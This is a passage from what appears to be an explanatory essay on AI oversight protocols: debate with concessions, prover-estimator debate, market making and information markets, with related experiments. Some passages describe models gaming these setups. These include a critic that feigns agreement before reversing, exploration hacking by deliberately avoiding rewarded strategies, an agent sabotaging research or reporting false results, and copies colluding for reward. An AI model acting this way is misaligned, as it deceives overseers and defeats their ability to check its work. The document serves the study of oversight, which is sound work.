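| 2 | 15 | 10% | 25% | 7.7% |
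| 4 | 15 | 20% | 25% | 15.8% |
| 2 | 35 | 5% | 12.5% | 4.4% |

When checking takes twice as much effort, Bob checks just as often as before, but Alice lies twice as often. With a larger penalty, Bob checks half as many claims, yet fewer false claims go unchallenged because Alice lies less. Judy therefore can't tell how much to trust an unchallenged claim from how much checking Bob seems to do.

Obfuscation makes the point deduction for checking matter more. If a check finds the error only 1% of the time, it is worth at most 0.2 points to Bob, even when he is certain that the claim is false. He would never check if each check deducted 2 points from his score.

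### Concessions in recent experiments

Many debate experiments do not let debaters stay silent. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) assumes that both debaters "will faithfully engage in an adversarial debate". In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues gave each debater a side to defend and exactly three turns. They also told the debaters to keep to a consistent line of reasoning, because models trained to be truthful might otherwise converge on the same position.

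Debate still helped people in that experiment. Human judges chose the right answer 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% afterwards, while those who dealt with a single adviser did not improve. The debaters could not concede, so the benefit came from their arguments. Results for weaker AI judges were mixed.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, let the critic concede and observed what happened during training. One model played both Alice, who solved a mathematics problem, and Bob, who criticised the solution. A weaker model then voted eight times on whether Alice's answer was correct. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob received the rest.

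The standard prompt told Bob to confirm correct solutions. He often did so early in training, but rarely by the end. Bob gets nothing if he admits that a solution is correct and the judge believes him, whereas a quibble that wins one vote in eight earns him 0.125. Bob learned the same behaviour when a different prompt asked him for the strongest case against Alice.

That second prompt included advice for a critic who can't find an error. Bob should point the judge to the part that most needs checking, and he should not suggest that the solution is correct, since "isolating the mistake is difficult, and you may have missed it". This is sensible when an error may be hidden, because it keeps Bob from endorsing a solution just because he didn't find an error in it.

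Bob's reluctance to concede probably wasn't due to ignorance. When Kenton and colleagues rewarded him directly for classifying solutions as right or wrong, he learned to do so reasonably well, but his reward in the debates gave him no reason to share that judgement. Training with Bob was still useful. Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, against 72.6% without him, and the judge stayed reliable for longer. The researchers had to limit the length of his critiques because he otherwise won almost every debate by writing at length. Early trials that allowed draws did about as well as training without a critic, or worse.

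A concession can even be a tactic. In another training experiment on competition mathematics, the critic learned to say in its first reply that the solution appeared correct, then declare it incorrect in its final turn, when its opponent could no longer answer.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) removed the penalty for conceding. A proposer answered a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a critic running on the same model said whether it agreed. Under the instructions for the programming problems, both could win if the answer was right and the critic agreed, but the critic would lose if it rejected an answer that the judge considered correct.

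They compared the critics' verdicts with the true answers. The percentages below follow from their counts:

| Critic | All answers that were wrong | Wrong answers among those the critic accepted | Share of wrong answers the critic accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (puzzles) | 38% | 12% | 22% |
| Opus 4.6 (puzzles) | 40% | 26% | 51% |
| gpt-oss-120B (code) | 32% | 21% | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-122B (code) | 26% | 9% | 27% |
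| Qwen3.5-35B (code) | 35% | 19% | 37% |

A critic's agreement was evidence that an answer was right in every case, but the strength of that evidence varied widely. When the larger Qwen model accepted an answer, the chance that the answer was wrong fell by about two thirds. When gpt-oss accepted one, that chance fell by only a third, and gpt-oss accepted more than half of the wrong answers it was given.

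Some of these mistakes would occur even if the critic reasoned perfectly. A critic that wins by being right about the answer should agree whenever it thinks the answer is more likely right than wrong, even if it sees a 40% chance of a bug. Sincere agreement therefore shows only that the critic puts the chance of an error below half. But many of the errors came from poor checking. Another AI model reviewed the transcripts and found that in 85% to 100% of mistaken agreements, the critic had adopted the proposer's framing of the problem instead of testing it.

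Some judges also did less of their own checking when a critic was present. Among the correct verdicts reviewed, the judge paired with gpt-oss had done its own checking in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. It often deferred to whatever the proposer and critic agreed on. The judge paired with the smaller Qwen model also checked less, and debate did not make either judge significantly more accurate. The other three judges kept checking, and all became more accurate. Elasky and colleagues recommend letting critics agree and letting judges decide that neither side has supported its case.

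## Prover-estimator debate: one side sets the odds, the other must bet

When one step in Alice's hundred-step argument is false and Bob can't tell which, he won't bet against any particular step, and under ordinary debate rules his refusal helps her. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes rules that require Alice to bet instead. Alice, the prover, answers the question and splits her answer into sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, states how probable each sub-claim is, without having to find the false one. Alice must then bet that one of his probabilities is wrong. If neither of them can locate the error, she has no profitable bet.

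### The rounds

Bob's probabilities work as prices. When he prices a claim at q, Alice chooses a number a, which is −1 if she thinks the price is too high, 0 if she thinks it is about right, and +1 if she thinks it is too low. Her gain is proportional to

a(x − q),

where x is 1 if the claim comes out true and 0 if it comes out false. Bob loses whatever she gains. Choosing +1 is like buying a contract from him at q, and choosing −1 is like selling him one. The debate runs as follows:

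1. Alice says whether the main claim is true, and Bob gives it a price. A random draw then comes up "true" with a probability equal to that price. If the draw matches Alice's answer, she earns a small starting reward.
2. Alice bets −1, 0 or +1 on Bob's price for the current claim. She then splits the claim into sub-claims, whose answers settle it under an agreed rule, such as "all must be true" or "most must be true".
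3. Bob prices the sub-claims. His price for each one can depend on the answers to the earlier ones.
4. Another random draw gives every sub-claim an answer, using Bob's prices as the probabilities. These answers determine x for the current claim and settle Alice's bet.
5. Alice picks one sub-claim. It becomes the current claim, at the price Bob gave it, and the next round starts from step 2.
6. In the last round, the claim is simple enough for Judy to check. Alice bets on its price, and Judy's answer settles the bet.

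Until the last round, the bets only test whether Bob's prices agree with each other. He could give false but consistent prices for several rounds, and Alice would have to wait to profit from them. The stakes therefore grow each round by a factor of ρ, which limits how fragile Alice's argument may be. With three rounds before the last one and ρ = 4, the starting reward is 1/256, and the formula for Alice's gain is multiplied by 1/64, then 1/16, then 1/4, and finally 1.

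### Ten sub-claims, one of them false

Suppose the main claim is false, and Alice supports it with ten sub-claims that would prove it if they were all true. Nine are true, but neither side can tell which one is false. Bob assigns a probability of 0 to the main claim and 0.9 to each sub-claim.

Alice picks a sub-claim at random, and Judy checks it. If Alice bets that the price is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 once, so her expected gain is

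0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

If she bets that the price is too high, she gains 0.9 once and loses 0.1 nine times, which also averages zero. Choosing 0 also earns nothing. Under the older rules, Bob would have had to challenge one of the ten sub-claims and would have lost nine times in ten. Now his price of 0 for the main claim stands unless Alice can find a fault in his prices, so declining to bet counts against her argument.

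It matters that the payment depends on the size of the error. If Alice instead earned one point for naming the right direction and lost one for naming the wrong one, she could say "too low" every time and gain 0.8 points on average.

Bob's prices for the sub-claims must also fit his price for the main claim. If the ten sub-claims were drawn as true or false independently, all ten would come up true 35% of the time, and Alice could profit by betting that his price of 0 for the main claim was too low. He avoids this by giving the first sub-claim a probability of 9/10, the second 8/9 if the first was true, and so on, down to 0 for the last if the other nine were true. After a false one, he gives the rest a probability of 1. Each draw of the ten then contains exactly one false sub-claim, and the overall price of each sub-claim is still 0.9. In ordinary debate, Judy could not settle conditional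 probabilities like these without checking the other steps. Here the random draw tests them against Bob's own price for the main claim, and Judy checks only one sub-claim.

All this assumes that Alice doesn't know where the error is. If she planted it, she can steer the debate to the false sub-claim, bet that 0.9 is too high, and gain 0.9 every time. A commenter on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a shorter online account of the protocol, asked about this case. Irving answered that Alice and Bob should be the same model or similar ones, and Bob should be able to see Alice's reasoning or context. If Alice is a much stronger model, he expects her to find arguments that Bob can't defend against.

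### What Alice reveals by choosing 0

Choosing 0 is a refusal to bet on either side. Judy learns more from it than from a refusal only to buy, because a risk-neutral Alice with a definite credence should choose 0 at a price of 0.9 only if her credence is also 0.9. If she knew the answer, she would buy or sell. In the last round, a 0 therefore suggests that Alice knows no more about the sub-claim than Bob does.

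The honest prover in Brown-Cohen and colleagues' proof never chooses 0. She knows the answer to every sub-claim and always bets towards the truth, so she cannot lose a bet that Judy settles correctly.

Alice also has less reason to fear that Bob knows more than she does. He has to announce his price first and then take whichever side she leaves him, so his taking the bet is no evidence against her. His price may be evidence, though. If Alice's credence was 0.7 and Bob announces 0.1, she may suspect that he knows something and lower her credence to, say, 0.3, but she would still expect to gain by buying at 0.1. Suspicion alone leads a risk-neutral Alice to choose 0 only if she fully adopts Bob's price as her own credence. If she dislikes risk or has no definite credence, she may choose 0 at a wider range of prices.

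In the earlier rounds, a 0 is harder to interpret because the bet's outcome depends on Bob's next estimates, not on whether the claim is true. Suppose the claim is true and Bob gives it a probability of 0.2, but Alice expects his estimates for the sub-claims to imply only 0.1. If she bets that 0.2 is too low, she expects to lose this round, although she can win more later by pursuing the sub-claim he has misjudged. If she considered only the current round, she might choose 0 even if she were certain the claim was true.

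A refusal earns the same as a bet that breaks even, so an overseer learns more from Alice's average winnings than from how often she chooses 0.

### How fragile an argument may be

An honest Alice can profit only if a large lie about the main claim forces Bob into a noticeable lie about at least one sub-claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call the condition that guarantees this ρ-stability. Suppose Bob's overall price for each sub-claim is within e of the truth, where the truth is 1 or 0. The argument is ρ-stable if the random draw then gives the wrong answer to the main claim with probability at most

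ρe,

however Bob arranges his errors.

Suppose the agreed rule is that a drug works if more than half of 60 trials support it, and 40 do. For Bob to price the claim that it works at 0, at least 10 of those 40 trials must come out against the drug in every draw. His prices for the 40 trials can then average at most 0.75, so Alice can find a trial that he has priced at least 0.25 too low. An error of 1 about the drug therefore forces an error of at least 0.25 on some trial, so ρ is 4.

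If only 31 of the 60 trials supported the drug, Bob could reverse the conclusion by changing one trial in each draw. He could assign each of the 31 a probability of about 0.97, leaving Alice almost nothing to win. In this case ρ would be 31. When every sub-claim must be true, as in the earlier example, ρ equals the number of sub-claims.

The original definition of stability mistakenly required ρ to be below 1, so that Bob's errors would shrink on the way from the sub-claims to the main claim. But Bob can make his errors coincide. Suppose that with probability e he draws a set of wrong answers that reverses the conclusion, and otherwise draws the right ones. Each of his estimates is off by at most e, but the conclusion is also wrong with probability e, so ρ cannot be less than 1. In July 2026 Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected the definition to allow for such errors.

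### What honest and dishonest provers earn

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two main results. Write V for Alice's total reward and d for the number of rounds before Judy's check.

The first result, completeness, concerns an honest Alice who can answer the question and every sub-claim. If her argument is ρ-stable at every level, then against any Bob, however much computing power he has,

E[V] ≥ 1/ρ^(d+1).

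The second, soundness, covers any strategy that Alice might use. For each one there is a Bob, who needs only a limited amount of extra computation, against whom her average reward over all the questions is at most

P(Alice's answer is correct)/ρ^(d+1) + η.

The designer can make the margin η as small as they like, though a smaller margin requires more computation from Bob. If Alice always answers wrongly, she therefore earns at most η on average, even if her arguments are unstable and nobody can answer the sub-claims.

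We can see why honesty pays by adding up the rounds. Let e_k be the size of Bob's error about the current claim when k rounds remain before Judy's check. An honest Alice bets towards the truth and picks the sub-claim he has priced worst. In that round she expects to gain at least

(e_k − ρe_(k−1))/ρ^k,

which is Bob's error about the current claim minus the most he can hide by misjudging the sub-claims. She gains e_0 in the last round. When the rounds are added together, all the terms cancel except the first, so her bets earn at least e_d/ρ^d in total. Her starting reward averages (1 − e_d)/ρ^(d+1), which shrinks as Bob's first price gets worse, but the bets more than make up for it. Bob loses least by telling the truth from the start.

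If both sides are honest, Alice's bets earn nothing and she receives only the starting reward, which is 1/256 (about 0.004) when ρ = 4 and d = 3. If Bob insists that a true claim is false, her expected reward is at least 1/64.

The soundness result lets Bob adapt to Alice, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues analyse Stackelberg equilibria, in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob gives his best response. They show that if stable, answerable arguments exist for almost all questions, Alice answers almost all questions correctly in any such equilibrium. An overseer can also check Alice's average reward. If Bob is well trained and her reward stays well below 1/ρ^(d+1), training has not produced a reliably honest prover with stable arguments. If Bob is careless, he could give any prover too much reward. Even with a well-trained Bob, the guarantee covers an average over many questions, so the result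 of a single debate may be wrong.

### True arguments that don't pay

Suppose Alice has a correct proof in which each claim splits into ten smaller ones, over five levels, giving 100,000 steps that must all be true. The overseer has set the stakes for ρ = 4. Bob can deny the conclusion outright and spread his error across the steps, so that his probabilities are off by 0.1 at the first level, 0.01 at the second, and 0.00001 by the time Judy checks. Although Alice is honest, she earns 0.00001 instead of the 0.00024 she would have earned if Bob had agreed with her. Bob does better by denying the proof than by accepting it, and Alice's reward is hard to distinguish from what a dishonest prover would earn.

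The overseer could set ρ to 10, which would again make telling the truth Bob's best policy. But this would also shrink the difference in reward between honest and dishonest provers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that training needs a number of debates proportional to ρ^d before it gives a useful signal. With ρ = 10 and five levels, ρ^d is 100,000, which equals the number of steps in the proof.

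Elizabeth Barnes, whose debates at OpenAI had run into obfuscated arguments, was impressed by the theory but didn't think it should change people's minds much about whether the problem was solved. In comments on the online summary, Barnes pointed out that an overseer could always have safely ignored any argument that might hide an error. The hard part was telling honest arguments of that kind from dishonest ones, and Barnes did not think the protocol did this in the original examples. Irving agreed that the result left open how often obfuscation is a problem in practice. Barnes hoped for a protocol that could show when the debaters could find any flaw that existed, so that an overseer could trust some long, fragile arguments because the debaters understood them well.

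Alice can make some fragile arguments stable. If each basic claim has enough independent evidence behind it, she can settle the claim by a majority vote over the evidence, a technique that goes back to John von Neumann, so that a few mistakes don't change the result. But the protocol doesn't check that the evidence is independent, and if several studies share the same mistake, a false claim can pass. Instability alone makes the protocol less useful but not less safe, whereas relying on this kind of vote makes safety depend on independence too. A single wrong step can ruin a mathematical proof, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters write computer-checkable proofs for mathematics and use the protocol for claims that rest on noisier evidence.

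### How Bob finds his prices

The soundness proof builds Bob's prices by removing Alice's profitable bets one at a time. Suppose he starts by pricing each of the ten sub-claims at 0.5. If Alice always bets "too low" on a random sub-claim, she gains 0.4 on average. Bob raises his prices to 0.9, where that strategy is no longer profitable. He then finds another profitable strategy and corrects for it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the corrections must end after a limited number of steps, because each one brings the prices closer to the truth on average.

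Nobody can run this procedure, because every correction requires knowing the true answers. The proof shows only that suitable odds exist and that Bob could compute them with a limited number of queries to Alice's strategy. In training, Bob would have to find them some other way.

For m sub-claims per round and a question of n bits, the July 2026 proof gives Bob a computation whose size is at most proportional to

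m × 2^(3m) × n × d²/η².

With ten sub-claims, the factor 2^(3m) is more than a billion, so m has to stay small. The margin η also has to be smaller than the honest prover's reward. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, η must be below 1/256, so 1/η² is more than 65,000. These figures are upper bounds from a proof, and a trained model might manage with much less, but they make it uncertain whether a Bob of realistic size could learn to set the odds well.

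### Sampling instead of betting

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) keeps the stability condition but drops the bets. In its protocol, Alice answers each of her sub-claims. If her argument is too fragile, Bob shows this and she loses at once. Otherwise, he picks a sub-claim at random, with weights calculated from the argument's structure, and she must defend her answer to it. The process repeats until the remaining claim is simple enough for a person to judge.

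In the drug example, Bob would pick one of the 40 trials that Alice says support the drug. If the drug doesn't work, she must be wrong about at least 10 of them, so he has at least a 1 in 4 chance of picking a false one. Over d rounds, the chance of exposing a false claim is at least 1/ρ^d. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, that is 1 in 64, and at that rate it would take about 290 separate debates to catch a false claim with 99% probability. Suppose Judy thought the claim had a 50% chance of being false, and a false claim would be caught exactly 1 time in 64. If Alice survived one debate, Judy's estimate would fall only to 49.6%.

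Bob's choices no longer reveal what he believes. He always challenges something, and a random draw determines which sub-claims he passes over, so Judy has no reason to treat an unchallenged sub-claim as a concession. The guarantees are also stronger. They apply to each question separately, and each side does best by following the rules honestly, whatever the other does.

Fragile arguments remain a problem. Li and colleagues prove that if a checker can learn human judgements only by asking for them one at a time, the number of questions needed is at least proportional to ρ^d. A protocol that needs fewer questions would have to use some information about how people arrive at their judgements.

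### A place in a safety case

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, worked out how a developer might use prover-estimator debate to argue that an AI system is safe. Their example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company, in a data centre with no outside connection. They worry that the agent might sabotage the research, for instance by reporting false results. The developer would have to establish four things:

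- Training has brought the agent close to the best strategy in the debate game.
- An agent playing that strategy gives wrong answers only rarely.
- Continued training during use keeps the error rate low.
- The agent can't cause a disaster with the few errors that remain.

The theorems bear mainly on the second point. Buhl and colleagues compare debate to a computation too large to run, in which the debaters explore every possible argument and people judge all of them. The protocol would reproduce only a slightly altered version of that computation's results, so the developer must show that small alterations don't matter. Buhl and colleagues did not yet know how to support this claim and left its evidence section blank. They expected unstable questions to produce no answer, which would be safe but unhelpful.

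They also identified ways a false argument could survive. Alice might use the same word in different senses in different sub-claims, and a judge who sees only one sub-claim would not notice. Cross-examination by copies, as in the experiments at OpenAI, is meant to prevent this, but prover-estimator debate doesn't include it. If human judges have a consistent bias, Alice may also be able to choose sub-claims on which they contradict themselves. Charlie Steiner, commenting on the online summary, observed that Bob would then lose either for disagreeing with the judges or for being inconsistent.

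The first point depends on whether the agent tries to win. A model might avoid a rewarding strategy so that training doesn't reinforce it, which researchers call exploration hacking. Alice might then choose 0 even though she knows Bob's odds are wrong. Buhl and colleagues consider this a major gap in their argument. One of their ideas is to estimate how much reward the agent could be missing by taking many samples from a trusted model and keeping the best.

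### The first training experiment

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) ran what they describe as the first complete test of the protocol with language models. They tested Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards, on questions about passages several thousand words long. Larger models acted as the judge.

Guan and Hou's training departed from the theory in some ways. They trained Bob directly to give accurate probabilities, using the Brier score, instead of having him learn from winning or losing bets. They updated him five times for every update to Alice, following the advice of Brown-Cohen and colleagues to let Bob adapt to her before she changes again. They trained Alice by reinforcement learning, rewarding her for exposing Bob's errors and for breaking problems down in ways that led to correct answers.

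Neither side learned much. The smallest model playing Bob stayed around 60% accuracy, and the errors in its probabilities kept fluctuating. The smallest model playing Alice usually earned negative rewards, and its behaviour barely changed from the original model's. With the larger models, Alice's reward hovered near zero. In a sample debate with the 3-billion-parameter model, Alice's sub-claims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and Bob's estimates stayed near 0.5.

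Guan and Hou conclude that incentives that are good in theory do not necessarily produce good behaviour under ordinary training methods, and they argue that model size is not the only cause. But their experiment can't rule out simpler explanations. They list small models, short debates and unreliable judging among the limitations, and they did not test obfuscated arguments. Because Alice hardly changed, the results are better evidence of how hard it is to get training started than of where it would eventually lead.

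In theory, a reward near zero means that Alice's arguments don't hold up against a well-calibrated Bob. But here Bob was poorly calibrated, and Alice's reward was low mostly because she failed to learn how to bet. Under the original payoffs, a prover who knew the answers could have gained about 0.5 on every final bet against estimates near 0.5.

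## Markets as oversight, and what it means when trading stops

In prover-estimator debate, Bob sets odds on each claim and Alice bets against them. Evan Hubinger's earlier *AI safety via market making* (2020) divides the work similarly. One model predicts what a person will finally think about a question, and another is rewarded for arguments that change the prediction. Training continues until the predictions stop moving. The overseer then treats the stable prediction as the view she would hold after hearing every relevant argument. Here too she draws a conclusion from inaction, because she assumes the second model would have moved the prediction if it could.

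### Predicting Judy's final view

Suppose the question is whether a program is secure. Bob is the predictor, Alice supplies the arguments, and Judy is the person whose opinion they care about.

1. Bob gives a probability that Judy will answer yes at the end.
2. Alice sees his prediction and writes an argument to move it as far as possible, in either direction.
3. Bob reads the argument and predicts again.
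4. When his predictions stop changing, Judy reads all of Alice's arguments and states her own probability, J.

Bob's penalty for a prediction of r is

−J ln r − (1 − J) ln(1 − r),

which is smallest when r equals J. Alice's reward in each round is the distance that Bob's prediction moves. If her argument takes it from 0.6 to 0.85, she earns 0.25. After training, the developer discards Alice, and Judy asks Bob for his predictions without reading any arguments.

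Hubinger compares this to a market whose traders can influence the event they bet on. If a contract costs 60 cents and a trader can raise the chance of the event to 85%, she can buy, act, and expect to gain 25 cents. A price that stays at 60 cents suggests that no trader has such an action. In Hubinger's scheme the actions are arguments, so a steady 0.6 suggests that no argument would change Judy's mind.

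Alice must care only about her reward in the current round. Suppose she has a decisive argument that would take Bob from 0.5 to 0.9. If she uses it immediately, she earns 0.4. If she plans ahead, she may first use a weak argument for the other side to bring him down to 0.3, then use the decisive one, and earn 0.8 in total. Christiano had found a similar weakness in Katja Grace's older idea of paying a liar whenever the liar's information changes your mind. He concluded that a liar who planned ahead would split the information into tiny pieces. Hubinger thought it should be easier to check that a model isn't planning beyond one step than to check how far ahead it plans.

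To discourage lies, Hubinger borrows cross-examination from debate, so that Alice can earn a reward by exposing her own lie from an earlier round.

### Shah's objections

Rohin Shah raised several objections, including one about efficiency, in the same comment thread where Barnes defended making debaters pay to continue a dispute. Suppose Judy wants the sum of 1,024 numbers, and each argument can add only two numbers. Debaters can settle the total in about ten steps by repeatedly choosing a half whose sum they dispute. Under market making, Judy has to be able to reach the total herself, which takes 1,023 additions.

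Hubinger replied that Alice could cite Bob's own predictions. She might argue that the total is 500 because Bob gives 240 for the first half of the list and 260 for the second. If Bob is right about all shorter lists, Judy only has to check one addition. Shah objected that Judy would then be trusting predictions she couldn't verify, including bad ones from early in training. In arithmetic, Judy can insist that each argument use predictions about shorter lists, but for most questions it isn't clear what the simpler case would be.

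Shah's coin example raises a more basic doubt about whether a truthful prediction would be stable. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 tossed coins landed heads. Alice and Bob can see all of them, but Judy sees only the coins Alice shows her, one per argument. Judy counts each coin she hasn't seen as half a head, so her estimate starts at 500. If Alice shows her ten coins at random, about six will be heads, and her estimate will end at about 501. Bob knows the true number is 600, but training rewards him for predicting Judy's final estimate, so he predicts about 501.

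Each coin Alice shows moves Bob's prediction by almost half a head on average, because he can't tell which coin she will show next. She earns something in every round as a result. She would earn nothing if Bob reported 600 throughout, so training gives her a reason to avoid the truthful outcome. Shah suspected this could happen even with enough rounds to show every coin. Alice could show a coin in some rounds and nothing in others, leaving Bob unsure how much Judy would end up seeing.

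Hubinger replied that Alice could tell Judy not to trust an argument because Bob predicts that she shouldn't find it convincing. Shah accepted that this might work in the limit, if Judy could trust Bob's answers and relying on them didn't derail training. Hubinger also said that Alice's random strategy was not short-sighted in the sense he required. He wanted her to take Bob as he is and choose whatever changes his prediction most, without considering how her habits will shape his training.

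Shah replied that Alice doesn't have to consider it. Once Bob has adapted to the random strategy, it earns her a reward in each separate round, so ordinary training could reinforce it. Hubinger acknowledged that ordinary training doesn't guarantee the short-sightedness he wanted. He proposed enforcing it by inspecting the models' reasoning during training, but did not know whether this would work. Shah's objection therefore still applies to the scheme as people could build it today.

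The comments also describe other ways a prediction could settle on the wrong answer. Alice's first argument might persuade Judy to change her mind and ignore everything that follows, and Bob could then predict her final view perfectly. Another commenter asked what Bob would have told someone in 1690 who wanted to know whether liberal democracy was a good idea, a question people are still arguing about. If training stops after a fixed number of rounds, Bob learns to predict whatever Judy thinks at that point. Hubinger intended training to continue until the predictions converged, but could not say how Bob would handle questions that take longer to settle than any he had trained on.

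### Paying for the first trade

Alice has to argue in every round of Hubinger's scheme, but traders in an ordinary prediction market can stay out. By the no-trade theorems, rational traders with a common prior should stay out if private information is their only reason to bet. Hanson (2003) describes a simpler problem in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*. If one person knows something about an event and everyone else knows that they themselves know nothing, nobody will bet against her, so the market can't reveal what she knows. An AI system would be in her position if it were the only one to find a security flaw.

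Hanson's solution is an automatic market maker that will always trade, at the overseer's expense. In effect, the traders share a single scoring rule. Anyone may replace the current probability with a new one, and is paid for how much better the new one scores than the one before it. Under the logarithmic version, a trader who moves the price from q to q′ receives

b ln(q′/q) if the claim is true, and

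b ln((1 − q′)/(1 − q)) if it is false.

The overseer chooses b, which sets the size of the stakes. Suppose b is 100 points, the price is 0.5, and Alice's credence is 0.8. To move the price to 0.8, she buys about 139 contracts for 92 points. If the claim is true, they pay 139 points and she gains 47. If it is false, she loses the 92. Her expected gain is 19 points. Moving the price only to 0.7 would earn her 17 on average, and moving it to 0.9 would earn 15, so she does best by stopping at her own credence.

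If Bob then moves the price from 0.8 to 0.95 and the claim is true, he gains 17 points. Judy pays the two of them 64 points altogether, which is what she would have paid one trader for going straight from 0.5 to 0.95. The intermediate prices cancel out, so her cost doesn't depend on how many people trade. If a question has n possible answers and they all start at the same price, the most she can lose is

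b ln n,

or 69 points for a yes-or-no claim. Starting from unequal prices, she can lose more if an unlikely answer proves correct. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, shows that her expected loss is still limited, to b times the entropy of the starting probabilities if she believes them.

The market maker's willingness to trade, like the computer's random offers, gives Alice no reason to doubt her claim. Earlier traders may have had information she lacks, but she can learn it from the price before she decides whether to trade. If she is risk-neutral and trading costs her nothing, she declines to trade only when the price matches her credence, as with a choice of 0 in the last round of prover-estimator debate.

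Real traders can stop trading while some of them still disagree with the price. Hanson defines equilibrium as the point where nobody wants to take on the extra risk of changing the price. In pilot runs for *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agents instructed to avoid risk rarely traded. They put most or all of their money into the available alternatives, and the experimenters dropped them from the study.

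Checking a claim also takes effort. With b at 100, someone who can learn the answer for certain expects to earn 69 points when the price is 0.5, but only 20 when the price is 0.95 and they think it is about right. If checking costs 30 points, they will check only in the first case, and in the second a 5% chance of a serious flaw will go unexamined. Judy would have to raise b above 151 to make that second check worthwhile. *lmsr subsidy parameter is the price of information* treats b as what the overseer pays for information and suggests setting it by how important the question is.

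### When it pays to wait

Traders may also hold off trading because their information will be worth more later. *Informational Substitutes* (Chen and Waggoner, 2017) works out when this happens. Two pieces of information are substitutes if each is worth less once the other is known, and complements if each is worth more.

Suppose Alice can trade before Bob or after him, and b is 100. In one case, they have each run a separate test of the same claim. The claim's price starts at 0.5, and each test gives the right answer 80% of the time. In the other case, a program is secure only if both of its components are sound. Each component has a 50% chance of being sound, so the price starts at 0.25. Alice knows whether the first component is sound, and Bob knows whether the second is. The table gives Alice's expected gain if Bob trades honestly on what he knows.

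| What Alice and Bob know | Alice trades first | Alice waits for Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Two tests of the same claim | 19.3 | 12.6 |
| One component each | 21.6 | 34.7 |

In the first case, Alice should trade immediately, because Bob's test makes hers less valuable. In the second, she should wait, because her information will often settle the question once Bob has revealed his. If Bob can also wait, he has the same reason to do so. If both wait, the price stays at 0.25 even though their combined information gives the answer. *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets* (2022) finds the same pattern in a market where Alice trades, then Bob, then Alice again.

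Chen and Waggoner prove that, in every equilibrium, traders reveal all their information immediately if their signals are strong enough substitutes and delay as long as possible if the signals are strong enough complements. They found no general way to choose a scoring rule that turns a given set of signals into substitutes, so an overseer may not be able to prevent delay by changing the rule, but she can set a deadline. She can learn little from a price that has been still for an hour if trading continues for another week.

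Language models also hold information back, but they don't seem to time it well. In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, Galanis (2026) gave three model traders private clues that together determined whether a contract would pay out. They traded with a Hanson-style automatic market maker for three, six or nine rounds, and in some markets could post public comments. In 99% of the markets, the traders' public messages were on average shorter than their private notes. They revealed more in rounds 3, 6 and 9, even when the market was due to run for nine rounds, as if they expected it to end earlier. They did not reveal more on their own last turn, when they had nothing to lose by it.

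Galanis chose contracts for which rational traders should eventually move the price to the correct value. Across 1,772 markets, the median price of the correct answer was almost 1 in the two easier settings, 0.73 in a harder one and 0.5 in the hardest. The hardest was a version of the "dirty faces" puzzle, in which people must work out whether their own face is dirty from how others who can see it act or fail to act. In April 2026, Galanis ran 576 more markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These models did better in the three easier settings. In the hardest they failed about as often, but their markets tended to finish near 0.5 instead of strongly favoring the wrong answer. An overseer might take such a price to mean that no one has evidence either way, although the traders together had all the information needed and failed to combine it.

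### A correction that nobody has a reason to supply

In the component example, Alice and Bob wait because they expect to profit later. In other schemes, an informed trader never has a reason to reveal what they know. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) gives an example in which a buyer initially estimates the probability of an event at 0.1. A seller knows two facts. The first alone would raise the buyer's estimate to 0.4, and the second would then lower it to 0.2.

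Suppose the buyer pays 100 points for each unit by which she thinks the information has improved her expected logarithmic score. If she hears only the first fact, she believes the probability is 0.4 and pays 31 points. If she hears both, she pays 4 points. The seller therefore withholds the second fact, which would correct her estimate. Her estimate stays at 0.4, and she cannot tell this from a case in which 0.4 is right.

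The first fact alone left the buyer worse off. Given everything the seller knows, the probability is 0.2, and the buyer's original estimate of 0.1 would have scored about 5 points better than 0.4. If the market instead paid out according to whether the event happened, anyone who knew the correction could expect to earn 9 points by moving the price from 0.4 to 0.2. The silence is so damaging here because the seller's payment depends on what the buyer believes at the time.

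Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose a remedy for AI training that generalises Hubinger's scheme beyond yes-or-no questions. The overseer asks one copy of a model after another for information, until a copy expects to gain nothing by adding more. She rewards the contributions only after that, using everything she has learned to judge how much each one improved her decision. In the example, the copy that supplied the first fact would now lose 5 points, and the copy that supplied the correction would gain 9. A copy that supplied both facts together would gain 4. The overseer must not fix the number of copies in advance, because a fixed group could collude to maximise its reward.

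In equilibrium, the first copy says something that no later copy can profitably add to, and the others stay silent. The overseer can still be left with the wrong answer, even though this looks like the silence she wants. Suppose Judy is choosing between two versions of a program, and picking the better one is worth 1 point to her. She prefers the old version. An argument that the new one is better is easy to produce, but so is a misleading rebuttal. A reply to the rebuttal would settle the matter in favour of the new version, but it would take 100 points to produce. Since no copy will spend that much, the first copy expects its argument to fail and doesn't make it, so Judy keeps the worse version without hearing any objection. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh hope to prove a limit on such losses that depends on how many points it takes to defend the correct information.

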